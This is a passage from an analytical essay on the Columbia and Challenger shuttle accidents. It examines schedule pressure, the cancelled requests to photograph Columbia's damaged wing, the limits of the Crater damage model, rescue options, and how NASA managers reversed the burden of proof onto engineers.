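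The launch date for Node 2 was realistic at first, and managers assumed they could move it if necessary. In the summer of 2002, technical problems grounded all the shuttles. Discovery was also in long-term maintenance, which left two orbiters able to fly to the space station, so managers decided to modify Columbia for station missions after STS-107. By late summer, NASA needed to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. In September, managers moved several launches scheduled before Node 2 but kept the Node 2 date.

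Headquarters kept attention on the deadline. The shuttle and station program managers briefed O'Keefe each month, and usually more than half of their slides concerned the days of margin left before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters also distributed a screensaver that counted down to 19 February 2004. Employees found it funny because they did not believe NASA could make the date.

The schedule had no margin left by December 2002. Managers planned to have staff work through the winter holidays, and headquarters approved a third shift at Kennedy, which would gain eight days for each of two later flights. The station program cut back some tests and ran more tasks in parallel. Even so, one chart prepared for O'Keefe showed a most probable launch date between 19 March and 19 April, with the target still at 19 February. Also in December, the task force warned of "significant risk" in the Node 2 schedule.

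The plan included four launches in the five months up to February 2004, about the same rate as in 1985, when that pace strained the program even with four orbiters. Station flights also had to go in a fixed order, so a delay to one could push back all those after it.

### How far the schedule influenced the foam decisions

The Board asked people at NASA whether there was undue pressure to hold the date, and several senior managers firmly said no. But staff in both programs said that managers were heavily focused on Node 2, and some worried that safety would suffer. One doubted that people were getting enough time "to work the problems correctly". Another said that the schedule probably affected decisions "subconsciously", even if nobody wanted it to. The Board concluded that "the weight of evidence supports the workforce view".

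The documents support well the conclusion that there was schedule pressure, but it is harder to show that the pressure changed what managers did about the foam. The Board's formal finding was that the countdown and the importance of the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions, including those about the STS-112 foam strike. Elsewhere, the Board wrote more strongly that the need to meet the schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision not to record an anomaly. The more cautious formal finding fits the evidence better, because the Board quoted no manager or document giving the schedule as a reason for that decision.

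The timing does make it plausible that the schedule influenced the decision. This was the first known loss of bipod foam that managers did not classify as an In-Flight Anomaly. That classification would have required the tank project to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before STS-113 launched. A delay would have been unusually disruptive because, if the launch slipped beyond early December, the crew that STS-113 was to bring home would exceed its 180-day limit in space and NASA would miss the Node 2 date.

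Schedule pressure may explain how managers classified the STS-112 foam loss, but it cannot explain why they believed foam was harmless. The program had been growing more tolerant of foam since at least 1990, long before the Node 2 launch date was set. Managers who sincerely thought foam was a repair problem had little reason to delay a launch for it, even without a deadline. Without one, they might have recorded an anomaly and still closed it with the same weak rationale, as they had after earlier losses.

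### Ham's e-mail

Columbia's flight provides more direct evidence of concern about the schedule. Ham was to help manage the launch of the next mission, STS-114, due in about a month. At a Mission Management Team meeting on 21 January 2003, Columbia's sixth day in flight, she asked about the rationale for flying after STS-112 and said she hoped it had been good.

Later that morning she reviewed Smelser's slides and wrote to Dittemore. She summarised the argument that nothing had changed and that past foam loss had done no serious damage, and added, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review, and the Board found that neither had challenged the rationale there. Dittemore replied the next day that it was "worth looking at again".

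Ham answered that she had told Smelser to address the foam at a review the following Tuesday, even though he would have no new data by then. The review was for deciding whether to move Atlantis to the next stage of its preparation for STS-114. She wanted him "thinking hard about this now" instead of waiting for a formal action. Foam had come off the bipod ramp on at least two of the last three flights, and if NASA could no longer justify flying with this foam loss, it would have to delay STS-114 and probably Node 2.

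The Board took these messages as a sign that Ham's attention had moved from Columbia to the next launch. They can also be read more favorably, since she was pressing the tank project to take the foam seriously before anyone had recorded an anomaly. Either way, she raised the weak rationale as a problem for STS-114, although it was also one of the reasons for thinking Columbia was safe. The Board estimated that the piece that had struck Columbia's wing was about five times the size of the one from STS-112.

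## What happened to the requests for pictures of Columbia's wing?

The foam struck Columbia 81.9 seconds after liftoff on Thursday 16 January 2003, but nobody noticed until the next morning. At 9:30 a.m. on the 17th, engineers at Marshall reviewing the launch video saw a large piece of debris hit the left wing. Within an hour, colleagues at Kennedy found the strike on sharper film. Both groups belonged to the photo working group that had recommended classifying the foam loss on STS-112 as an In-Flight Anomaly.

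No one in the group could see what the debris had done. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA had five camera sites for tracking the shuttle until it was out of view. Two missed the strike, a third lost track of Columbia, a fourth was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and the fifth showed only the top of the wing. The group had never seen such a large piece of debris hit an orbiter so late in the climb, and its members wanted the US military, which could photograph spacecraft in orbit, to take pictures of the wing. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, for the pictures, and Hale agreed to look into it.

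Other people had already concluded that the strike was harmless, although no one had yet started to analyse it. That afternoon Michael Stoner, a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, wrote that RCC was "extremely resilient to impact type damage". He added that, according to an existing analysis, Columbia could survive one re-entry even with a hole in a panel. At 4:28 p.m. a manager in the Mission Evaluation Room logged that the contractors would not work on the problem over the holiday weekend, citing the toughness of RCC and a meeting with Ralph Roe, who ran the shuttle's vehicle engineering office.

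### A team without a manager

Engineers from NASA, United Space Alliance and Boeing formed the Debris Assessment Team to study the strike. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance led the team. The contractor had classed the strike as out of family. Under NASA's procedures, a group working on such a problem should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a shuttle program manager to direct it, but nobody gave the team that status. Program managers told it only that they expected results by 24 January.

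The Board thought the team was well led and had the right experts. But in the part of its report on the accident's organizational causes, it said the "single most compelling reason" for the poor communication that followed was the team's lack of connection to the Mission Management Team and the Mission Evaluation Room.

Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. From the launch pictures, they estimated that the debris measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches. They calculated that it had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second (511 miles per hour) and at an angle of less than 20 degrees. The Board later found these estimates remarkably accurate.

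### What Crater predicted

To work out the damage, they used Crater, a formula that Boeing normally applied on launch day to judge whether ice from the external tank might harm the tiles. Engineers had derived it from a 1966 equation for the pits that tiny meteoroids make in spacecraft. It gives the depth of damage to a tile:

*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *ρ*₁^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) ÷ (*S*^(1/4) × *ρ*₂^(1/6))

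Here *p* is the depth, *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the debris, and *ρ*₁ is its density. *V* is the part of the debris's speed straight into the surface, and *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S* and *ρ*₂ are the tile's strength and density. Below *V*₀ the formula predicts no damage. Above it, if the other quantities stay the same, a piece with twice the length and twice the diameter goes twice as deep.

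Engineers had checked Crater by firing foam at single tiles and dropping ice on them, using pieces no larger than 3 cubic inches. They had not tested larger pieces because they did not believe any could hit the orbiter. The larger of Boeing's two estimates of the volume of the foam that hit Columbia was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the size of the largest test piece. The Board later estimated 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the size. The foam's density and speed were within the tested range, but its diameter was about 6 inches, and the limit was 2 inches.

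The Boeing engineer who ran the calculation in Houston had training in Crater but had used it only twice before, and he had doubts about applying it to such a large piece. Until that month, more experienced colleagues in Huntington Beach, California, had done or supervised this work. Columbia's flight was the first without their involvement, and he did not consult them. In October 2002 the shuttle program had predicted that moving the work to Houston would increase the risk to missions until the end of 2003.

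Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. If this was right, the foam had exposed the aluminum underneath, and hot gas might burn through it during re-entry. The team discounted the result for two reasons. In the tests with small pieces, Crater had always predicted more damage than occurred, so engineers considered it conservative. The formula also did not include the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, which they expected to stop the foam.

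The second reason had some physical basis, but nobody had tested that layer against debris of this size. The first was weaker because the engineers assumed, without data, that a formula that overestimated the damage from small pieces would also overestimate it for a piece hundreds of times larger. A "conservative" tool is only reassuring if people are prepared to act on an alarming result, and here they found reasons to discount it.

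### The wing's front edge

The team had even less evidence about the RCC panels. It used a similar formula, which engineers had checked in 1984 with ice cylinders less than an inch thick and under four inches long. The formula predicted that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. A separate study of the debris's likely path identified 15 possible strike regions, most of them on the tiles. Only one was on the RCC, where the debris would have struck at 21 degrees.

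That was above the limit. But foam is less dense than ice, so the team judged that foam could strike at up to 21 degrees without penetrating. This adjustment was just enough to clear the one RCC case they had. Some engineers were uncomfortable with it, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

It was also wrong to stress density alone, because a 1,200-cubic-inch piece of foam has more than 500 times the volume of one of the ice cylinders. Even at foam's low density, it weighs about 1.7 pounds, over 20 times as much as a cylinder.

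In July 2003 the Board's investigators tested the assumption that foam could not seriously damage RCC. They fired a block of foam at an RCC panel, approximating the estimated weight and speed of the piece that hit Columbia, and it punched a hole about 16 inches across. The test disproved the assumption, though it could not show the exact size of the hole in Columbia's wing. The Board argued that NASA's safety experts should have had the authority to run such tests before the accident.

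### The three requests

The weekend's calculations gave the team a strong reason to want pictures, because if the foam had hit the tiles, the danger depended on where. Ordinary tile damage might be survivable, but damage near the seal of the landing gear door might let hot gas into the wheel well. On Sunday 19 January, Rocha asked a manager at Johnson whether anyone had arranged for the crew to inspect the wing, but he got no answer. The astronauts could not see the inner part of the wing's front edge from inside the cabin, and Columbia was not carrying a robot arm, so an inspection would have required a spacewalk.

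On Monday, a public holiday, the team met informally and agreed to seek pictures from the ground. The Mission Management Team did not meet that day, although program rules required it to meet daily during a flight. It met only five times in Columbia's sixteen days, and it first discussed the strike on Tuesday the 21st, after covering a jammed camera and a leaking water separator. Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, said the debris was not really a factor during the flight because "there is not much we can ...".

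By the end of Tuesday, NASA's managers had received three separate requests for pictures.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January, in person | Bob Page, photo working group | Wayne Hale, shuttle manager at Kennedy | Hale called a military liaison officer on 22 January |
| 21 January, by phone | Bob White, United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson | Austin called a Defense Department office the same day |
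| 21 January, by e-mail | Rodney Rocha, for the Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, shuttle engineering manager at Johnson | Shack told him on 22 January that the orbiter office was not asking for outside help |

White was passing on the concerns of his employees on the Debris Assessment Team. He asked Austin what it would take to get pictures. Austin told the Defense Department that he was only gathering information, but the officer who handled his call treated it as a request and started work on it.

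Rocha wrote to Shack after the team's first formal meeting, which lasted two hours and in which every member supported asking for pictures. He wrote that without pictures the answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible", and that the team could not narrow that range. He asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He also listed some things NASA might do if the wing was damaged, such as changing how the shuttle flew during re-entry.

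Such requests usually went through the Mission Evaluation Room to the Mission Management Team, and then to the flight dynamics officer, the person in Mission Control who dealt with the military. The Debris Assessment Team had had little contact with the managers on that route, so it chose to go through Rocha's division at Johnson. The Board thought this choice was partly why managers treated the request as something engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed.

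### Cancelled within 90 minutes

On the morning of Wednesday 22 January, five days after Page had spoken to him, Hale called a Defense Department representative at Kennedy and asked the military to start planning how to photograph Columbia. The representative was not the official contact for such requests, and Hale had not asked Ham for permission. To make the request official, he also called Phil Engelauf, a senior manager in Mission Control, who began to arrange it. Within an hour, staff at US Strategic Command were working out which telescopes or other equipment could take the pictures.

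Austin then phoned Ham to tell her what he and Hale had done. The Board pieced together what probably happened next. Ham asked Austin who wanted the pictures, and he mentioned his conversation with White. She then asked four other people whether they had a "requirement" for them: Roe, Engelauf, Loren Shriver of United Space Alliance, and David Moyer, the manager on duty in the Mission Evaluation Room. All four said they had not requested pictures and knew of no official request. At 8:30 a.m., no more than 90 minutes after the request was made, NASA's liaison officer called Strategic Command and cancelled it. He explained that NASA had found resources of its own and no longer needed the military's help. NASA never took any pictures of the wing.

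Ham later said publicly that she had not known the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures. This is possible, because the requests had reached her by a confusing route. Hale and Austin had both acted outside the official channel, and everyone she asked denied needing anything. But she did not ask the team itself, which was analysing the strike. If the Board's account is right, Austin had named White, whose employees were on the team, so one more phone call would probably have told her whether the team wanted pictures.

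She also had reasons for not wanting the pictures. Controllers would have had to turn Columbia to photograph the wing, interrupting the crew's experiments. According to notes obtained by the Board, she said that even if NASA saw something, "we couldn't do anything about it", and that the program did not want to spend the resources. Managers added that earlier pictures of shuttles in orbit had not been very sharp. But the Board found no sign that anyone at NASA or its contractors had asked how good new pictures would be or what they would cost. Nobody in the mission's operational chain of command had the security clearance needed to know what the military's cameras could do.

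Managers also relied on Calvin Schomburg, a Johnson engineer they considered the expert on the heat shield. He told them that any damage would only need repair after landing and that they did not need pictures. Schomburg knew about tiles but was not an expert on RCC, and the managers did not distinguish carefully between the two.

About an hour after the cancellation, Ham e-mailed Austin and Roe to ask whether NASA could say that foam was too light to cause dangerous damage to the orbiter. None of the replies supported such a general statement. Schomburg told Roe that a big enough piece could destroy enough tile to "burn a hole through the skin" at perhaps 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile positions on the underside. Schomburg expected only a gouge across two or three tiles this time. Austin began his answer with "NO". He said that reviews had never been able to rule out a catastrophe from debris,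 and he listed the RCC panels among the most critical areas. He sent it at 3:22 p.m., after the military had stopped work.

This exchange suggests that the managers did not simply think foam was harmless. They knew that the danger depended on the size, speed and location of the strike. They had estimates of the size and speed, and pictures were the best way to learn more about the location, but nobody reopened the request.

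The engineers on the Debris Assessment Team took the cancellation as a refusal of their own request, not knowing that it was mainly a response to Hale's call. A United Space Alliance manager had also told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory" need. Rocha drafted a strong protest but did not send it. On Thursday a Mission Control representative, Barbara Conte, offered to pursue the request for him. He declined because he thought the program's managers would still have to agree. She raised it anyway with Leroy Cain, the flight director for re-entry. After checking with Engelauf, Cain wrote that he considered it "a dead issue".

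### The meeting on 24 January

The crew heard about the strike late on Thursday evening, before the Debris Assessment Team had presented its results. Steve Stich, a flight director, e-mailed the commander, Rick Husband, and the pilot, William McCool, so that a reporter's question would not surprise them. He called the matter "not even worth mentioning" and said there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

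The Debris Assessment Team presented its analysis at 7 a.m. on Friday 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The briefing took 40 minutes and covered five damage scenarios, with a sixth still unfinished. The presenters stressed that they did not know where the foam had struck and that they had used Crater far outside its tested range. They spent most of the time on the tiles and little on the RCC. They concluded that their analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue.

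An hour later, McCormack summarised this for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the charts. Earlier in the meeting, Engelauf had reported telling the crew there were no concerns. McCormack said that the foam might have caused significant tile damage but that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He also mentioned "a lot of uncertainty in all this", including the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle.

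Ham asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace. McCormack agreed and said "we don't see any issue if it hit the RCC", a much firmer statement than the team's thin analysis could support. When he described how deep the tile damage might go, Ham asked whether it would be "a turnaround issue only", and he said yes. Schomburg then said he thought the flight was safe. Ham repeated this for people on the phone who could not hear him, and asked for questions. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the debris.

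In this meeting, McCormack reported the team's conclusion correctly, then mentioned the uncertainty about where the foam had hit, but only in passing. That uncertainty was a reason to get pictures. Nobody asked how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were wrong, or told the managers that the engineers still wanted to see the wing.

Over the weekend the team finished its last scenario, which assumed a gouge 30 inches long and 7 inches wide at the landing gear door. The engineers again predicted no burn-through. Rocha accepted the result on Sunday. He also complained to McCormack that Friday's meeting had left Ham with the impression that the work was complete. McCormack corrected that impression on Monday 27 January and told Ham that the final conclusion was the same.

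That day a manager at Johnson asked Rocha and several other engineers whether they agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue, and all of them did. The engineers never made a finding of danger for managers to overrule, but managers did refuse the information that might have led to one. On 29 January, William Readdy, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, discussed an offer of pictures from the Defense Department. Because the Mission Management Team had already decided that the strike was not a safety issue, he was willing to accept the offer only at low priority, and no pictures followed.

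### The engineers' slides

Edward Tufte, who had criticised the Thiokol charts, also studied a slide from the Debris Assessment Team's briefing, and the Board printed his analysis. The slide's title was "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" referred to the choice of model, but a hurried reader could take the title to mean that the tiles were probably fine. The most important fact was in the last line, where the engineers gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests.

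Tufte found that the slide used six levels of headings and bullet points for 11 short sentences. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings that ranged from a barely relevant test result to damage that could kill the crew. The engineers wrote "cubic inches" in three different ways. Tufte proposed retitling the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". The Board agreed that a senior manager could read the slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to life, and it criticised NASA for using slides instead of technical reports.

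The slide probably had little effect on the decision, though the criticism of it is fair. Ham had cancelled the request for pictures two days before the briefing. McCormack heard the engineers explain the uncertainties aloud, and he did not show their charts at the Mission Management Team meeting. A clearer slide might have prompted him to say more about the foam's size. Tufte's proposed title would have contradicted the engineers' conclusion, since they believed they could still learn something from Crater if they used it with judgment.

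### Could NASA have saved the crew?

Ham had said during the flight that little could be done about damage, and several NASA officials told the Board the same after the accident. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, disagreed and told a Senate committee it was "inconceivable" that NASA would have found nothing to do. On 2 May the Board asked NASA to study the options, and a flight director, John Shannon, drafted a rescue plan, according to a later story in The Washington Times (2003).

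The Board told NASA to assume, for its *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003), that it had discovered the damage early and acted quickly, whatever the risk. The assessment covers a repair in orbit and a rescue by Atlantis, which was due to launch on 1 March. The table gives the timetable for the rescue.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 January | Managers learn of the strike |
| 18 January | NASA obtains military pictures, which prove inconclusive |
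| 20 January | Two astronauts inspect the wing on a spacewalk and find the damage; Columbia's crew starts saving supplies |
| 20 January | Kennedy starts preparing Atlantis around the clock |
| 9 to 11 February | Atlantis can launch on any of three evenings |
| 10 or 13 February | Atlantis reaches Columbia, depending on the launch date |
| 15 February | Columbia runs out of the chemical that removes carbon dioxide from the air |

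To inspect the wing, one astronaut would have stretched from the edge of the cargo bay door to the wing, with towels taped to his boots to avoid damaging it. Another would have climbed down his body to look underneath. NASA thought this would be moderately difficult but likely to succeed. The crew would then have slept or rested as much as possible to breathe out less carbon dioxide. Atlantis would have arrived with four astronauts and flown close to Columbia for eight or nine hours while Columbia's seven crew members crossed over in spacesuits.

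A repair was much less promising. For a 6-inch hole in a panel, the astronauts would have stuffed metal tools into the wing, added bags of water and let the water freeze, only to delay the burn-through until the crew could parachute out at 34,000 feet. NASA could not show that this would work and considered success unlikely. If the hole was closer in size to the one in the July foam test, it would have been easier to find but harder to fill. Rocha's idea of changing the flight path would not have helped much either. During the mission, his team found no re-entry path that would greatly reduce the heating around the strike.

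The rescue also depended on everything going right. A launch on the second or third evening would have left about 36 hours before the air supply became critical. The Board wrote that NASA could prepare Atlantis with "no necessary testing skipped", but NASA listed several steps it would leave out, including practice countdowns, a leak test of the main propulsion system and the Flight Readiness Review. NASA rated the risk of skipping the tests as low or nonexistent, though it accepted that the plan was a best case with very little margin.

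Spaceflight Now reported that both plans had "virtually no chance" in reality, because the study rested on two assumptions. The first was that managers would have had proof of the damage by the third or fourth day. They had none, partly because they had not looked. The second was that NASA would launch Atlantis with the same kind of foam ramp that had just damaged Columbia. This is the stronger objection, since nobody can know whether NASA would have risked four more astronauts.

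Even so, the study undermines the argument for not taking pictures. Nobody at NASA had worked out in January whether a rescue was possible, so managers were relying on a guess. The Board said a rescue would have been "challenging but feasible" if NASA had confirmed the damage before 22 January, the day Ham cancelled the request. By that standard, the two requests made on the 21st were probably too late, because they left no time for a spacewalk if the pictures were unclear. Page had asked on the 17th, early enough to follow the study's timetable, but Hale did not call the military until the 22nd.

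## Who had to prove what?

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. NASA's written procedures put it on the people who wanted to fly, so a shuttle was supposed to stay on the ground unless someone could show that it was ready. A burden-of-proof reversal is a shift from requiring proof that a flight is safe to requiring proof that it is unsafe. Nobody at NASA rewrote the procedures to make this shift, so the evidence for it comes from what people remembered being asked and what managers did when nobody could be sure.

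### Thiokol tries to prove that the motor will fail

Robert Lund told the Rogers Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He and his colleagues tried to prove that the motor would not work, and failed. "The roles kind of switched," he said. He thought he should have noticed the switch at the time, but it took him several days.

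Boisjoly gave a matching account, quoting a colleague who said the engineers at the meeting had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Neither Boisjoly nor Lund testified that a Marshall manager had stated such a rule. Boisjoly inferred it from the tone of the comments on the call, and Lund described it as a "thought process" that Thiokol's people had got themselves into.

Both men were explaining themselves after a disaster, so Kilminster's fax is better evidence than their memories. In it, he listed the fact that the temperature data were not conclusive among the points supporting a launch. Under the normal rule, inconclusive data on whether a seal would work in the cold would have been a reason to wait.

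The reversed burden of proof changed how people argued that night, but Thiokol could still have stopped the launch without proving anything, because Hardy would not have gone against its advice.

Nobody could have met the standard Lund and Boisjoly described, as Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly, because five of the six joints held. Even a launch with a 30 percent chance of killing the crew will probably go well, so an honest analyst cannot prove that it will fail. The analyst can only show that the risk is too high, which requires the people in the discussion to have some idea of how much risk is too much.

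### Rockwell and the ice on the launch pad

Another contractor, Rockwell International, ran into the same difficulty a few hours later. It had built the orbiter, and its engineers were worried about ice. Because crews at Kennedy could not drain the pad's water pipes so close to a launch, they let the water run slowly to keep the pipes from freezing. They had never done this before. In the wind and cold, large amounts of ice formed on the tower beside the shuttle, and an inspection team found it around 2 a.m.

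Rockwell's engineers in California had about an hour to assess the ice, which they viewed over a television link. They calculated that ice falling from the tower would drift only about halfway to the orbiter. They were less sure about ice lying on the launch platform, which the engines might throw against the orbiter's tiles. They also knew that the boosters sucked in air at ignition. On earlier launches they had seen this pull in loose objects, but never from as far away as the tower, and they had no data on how it would affect the ice there.

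Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, phoned his managers in Florida at 8:45 a.m. Eastern time and told them to make sure NASA understood that "Rockwell feels it is not safe to launch". At the Mission Management Team meeting fifteen minutes later, his vice president Robert Glaysher put it more weakly. He first said that Rockwell could not give a 100 percent assurance, then changed this to "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly".

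Arnold Aldrich, who led the meeting, remembered Glaysher accepting NASA's analysis but declining to give "an unqualified go", because the ice added a small risk that nobody could quantify. Glaysher did not ask Aldrich to stop the launch. Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering at Kennedy, said Rockwell had not sounded the way it usually did when it said no. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, complained to Petrone that "maybe" was not an answer in a launch conference.

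NASA's managers had evidence of their own. Lamberth's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter even if the wind rose from 10 knots to 15, and engineers in Houston agreed. Richard Colonna, the orbiter project manager, added that even if the calculations were badly wrong, only the lightest ice would reach the orbiter, and the worst result would be repairs after landing. Lamberth and Colonna also thought ice would not bounce off the platform and hit the orbiter. But in the testimony the Commission quoted, Aldrich did not mention any calculation of what the boosters' suction would do.

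That morning Tom Moser, the director of engineering at Johnson, asked Rockwell's vice president of engineering, John Peller, whether dangerous damage was likely. Peller said it was probably unlikely but that he could not prove it wouldn't happen. He told investigators that he had never said "no-go", only that Rockwell could not prove the launch safe. He added, about proving safety, that "normally that's what we were asked to do". Peller worked for a different company from Lund and Boisjoly and was talking about a different hazard, so his account is good support for theirs.

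The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and agreed with Aldrich that it was hard to read as a recommendation against launching. It noted that Rockwell had not phoned Aldrich or other NASA officials with further objections after the meeting. But it also called the launch decision questionable and said NASA seemed to be "requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe to launch". The ice did not cause the accident.

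NASA's procedures implied that it was asking whether Rockwell could vouch for the launch, and Rockwell's answer to that question was a fairly clear no. The answer was ambiguous only if NASA was asking whether the company objected.

### A "mandatory" need for pictures

On the morning of 22 January 2003, Ralph Roe's deputy, Trish Petite, told two Johnson engineers that NASA should wait for the analysis of Columbia's damage before asking for pictures, but the analysts wanted the pictures for that analysis. Pam Madera had heard from a United Space Alliance manager that NASA would act only on a "mandatory need", and later that morning she put the rationale for "mandatory" viewing on the Debris Assessment Team's agenda.

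Most team members shrugged when the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked them what "mandatory need" meant. During the flight, they had thought the need for pictures was obvious, since they could not make a reliable prediction without knowing where the foam had hit. But they concluded that they could not point to a mandatory requirement. To get pictures, they had to show that the wing might be badly damaged, which they could not do without the pictures.

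Rodney Rocha saw the problem and warned, in a protest he wrote but did not send, that refusing to ask for help would guarantee that the team could not reach a confident answer. The next day Calvin Schomburg, the tile expert whom managers trusted, phoned Boeing's analysts to ask why they wanted pictures. The analysts compared the debris to a large cooler and said it had struck at 500 miles an hour. When he pressed them for more reasons, they said that with pictures NASA would at least know what had happened if the flight went terribly wrong. They asked why they were working so hard if managers already thought the damage was minor, and he answered that they were new and would learn from the exercise.

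It is not clear that any senior NASA manager set "mandatory" as the standard. Madera heard the word from a contractor, while Ham had asked people whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. But either word had the same effect. The Board concluded that the engineers had to "prove unequivocally" that the flight was in danger before managers would try to get pictures.

Managers asked for much less evidence when the answer was reassuring. On 24 January the Mission Management Team accepted a finding of no danger without asking a technical question. The finding relied on Crater, a formula the engineers had used far outside its tested range. Managers had not accepted the engineers' uncertainty as a good enough reason to take pictures, and they treated the flight as safe despite it.

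### The Board's comparison with Challenger

In its chapter comparing the accidents, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA had held both groups of engineers to its usual quantitative standard of proof, but had required them to prove that it was unsafe to fly rather than safe. Managers compared the engineers' warnings with earlier Flight Readiness Review decisions that had accepted O-ring erosion and foam loss. Those decisions relied on incomplete analyses of too little data, yet the engineers needed good data to overturn them.

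The Board also thought managers had ignored the engineers' best evidence, which was the qualitative observation that the cold and the size of the foam strike were both outside anything seen on earlier shuttle flights. It argued that "qualitative, subjective, and intuitive" standards suit such emergencies better than the usual standards. This goes too far, because Schomburg's view that the foam had done only minor damage was also qualitative and intuitive, and the managers were wrong to rely on it. An experienced engineer's intuition is a good reason to stop and investigate a possible danger, but a poor substitute for a test when deciding that there is none.

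Columbia was already in orbit when engineers raised their concerns, so NASA could no longer choose not to fly, as it could have with Challenger. The engineers were asking only to look at the wing, which should have taken much less evidence than stopping a launch.

### How the default decides the outcome

A simple model shows how much depends on the default. Suppose that launching today carries a chance *p* of losing the shuttle and its crew, that a loss would cost *L*, and that waiting would cost *D* and remove the danger. Launching is then the better choice only if the expected loss is smaller than the cost of the delay:

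*p* × *L* < *D*, or *p* < *D* / *L*

If a loss is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1 percent. Now suppose the evidence is so poor that it gives only a range for *p*. The table compares a rule under which the shuttle flies only if someone shows that *p* is below 0.1 percent with a rule under which it flies unless someone shows that disaster is more likely than not.

| Range for the chance of a loss | Someone must prove it safe (below 0.1 percent) | Someone must prove it unsafe (above 50 percent) |
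|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 percent | Fly | Fly |
| 0.01 to 5 percent | Wait | Fly |
| 1 to 30 percent | Wait | Fly |
| 60 to 90 percent | Wait | Wait |

The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is weak. If the estimated risk ranges from 1 to 30 percent, managers must delay the flight under a rule that requires proof of safety but may launch under one that requires proof of danger, even if everyone agrees on the evidence. Launching is clearly the worse choice here, because its expected loss is ten times the expected loss from waiting at a 1 percent risk and 300 times at 30 percent. The later estimate of at least 13 percent for a launch at 31°F falls within this range.

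The result does not depend much on the figure of 1,000. A 1 percent risk is worth taking only if a loss is no more than 100 times as bad as a delay, and a 30 percent risk only if it is no more than about three times as bad. It is hard to believe that losing seven lives and an orbiter was only 100 times as bad as waiting two days.

Requiring proof of safety can also make NASA delay launches unnecessarily. If the estimated risk ranges from 0.01 to 5 percent, the true risk may be well under the threshold. A program that required such proof for every vague worry would rarely fly.

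The same arithmetic applies to the pictures of Columbia. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance that the foam had done fatal damage, and a 10 percent chance that NASA could save the crew if it knew about the damage. Pictures clear enough to reveal the damage would have had a 0.1 percent chance of preventing the crew's deaths. They would have been worth taking if the downsides were less than a thousandth as bad as losing the crew. Nobody at NASA worked out how bad the downsides would be, but it is difficult to see how turning the shuttle and interrupting some experiments could have been that bad.

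### The case for the managers

A manager who applied the model literally would never have launched a shuttle. According to Feynman, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at about 1 in 100, which is ten times the model's threshold. No flight can be proved safe, and everyone on the teleconference knew that the shuttle was dangerous.

But the case for a delay depended on how much of the danger it would remove. Most of the shuttle's ordinary risk would still be there on Thursday, and NASA had accepted that risk in return for what the flights achieved. The added risk from the cold would go away when the weather warmed up. So Thiokol's engineers had to argue only that the cold added enough danger to justify a delay, not that a warm launch was safe, and Kilminster conceded in his own fax that the cold would slow the seals.

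Mulloy's complaint about getting a new temperature limit the night before a launch had some merit. He asked whether it was logical that the shuttle "has to be 53 degrees to fly". When a contractor withdraws its approval, a manager should find out why, because some objections are mistaken and a manager who accepts them all won't learn which are serious. Hardy said that people on all sides asked penetrating questions and that nobody kept anyone from speaking.

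Somebody should have settled the temperature limit long before. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the Rogers Commission that he would have expected such a limit in the Launch Commit Criteria and would not have launched below it. Without a limit, even a startling measurement had no official significance. On the morning of the launch, the ice team's infrared instrument read about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one. The team did not report these readings. Its leader, Charles Stevenson, told the Commission that there were no "red lines" for the boosters' temperature.

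Asking for data was therefore part of the managers' job. Larry Wear at Marshall had done it well that afternoon, asking whether the cold worried Thiokol before anyone at the company had raised it. But when Boisjoly said he had no data beyond what he had shown, Mulloy and Hardy saw this only as a weakness in the case for waiting. It weakened the case for launching at least as much, since they had little data either.

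### When old evidence stops counting

Mulloy thought Thiokol was proposing something new, but the new factor that night was the weather. The 24 earlier successful flights were evidence that the joint would hold in similar conditions, and the coldest O-rings on those flights had been at 53°F. That evidence doesn't cover colder launches, so whoever wants to fly in colder weather has to supply more.

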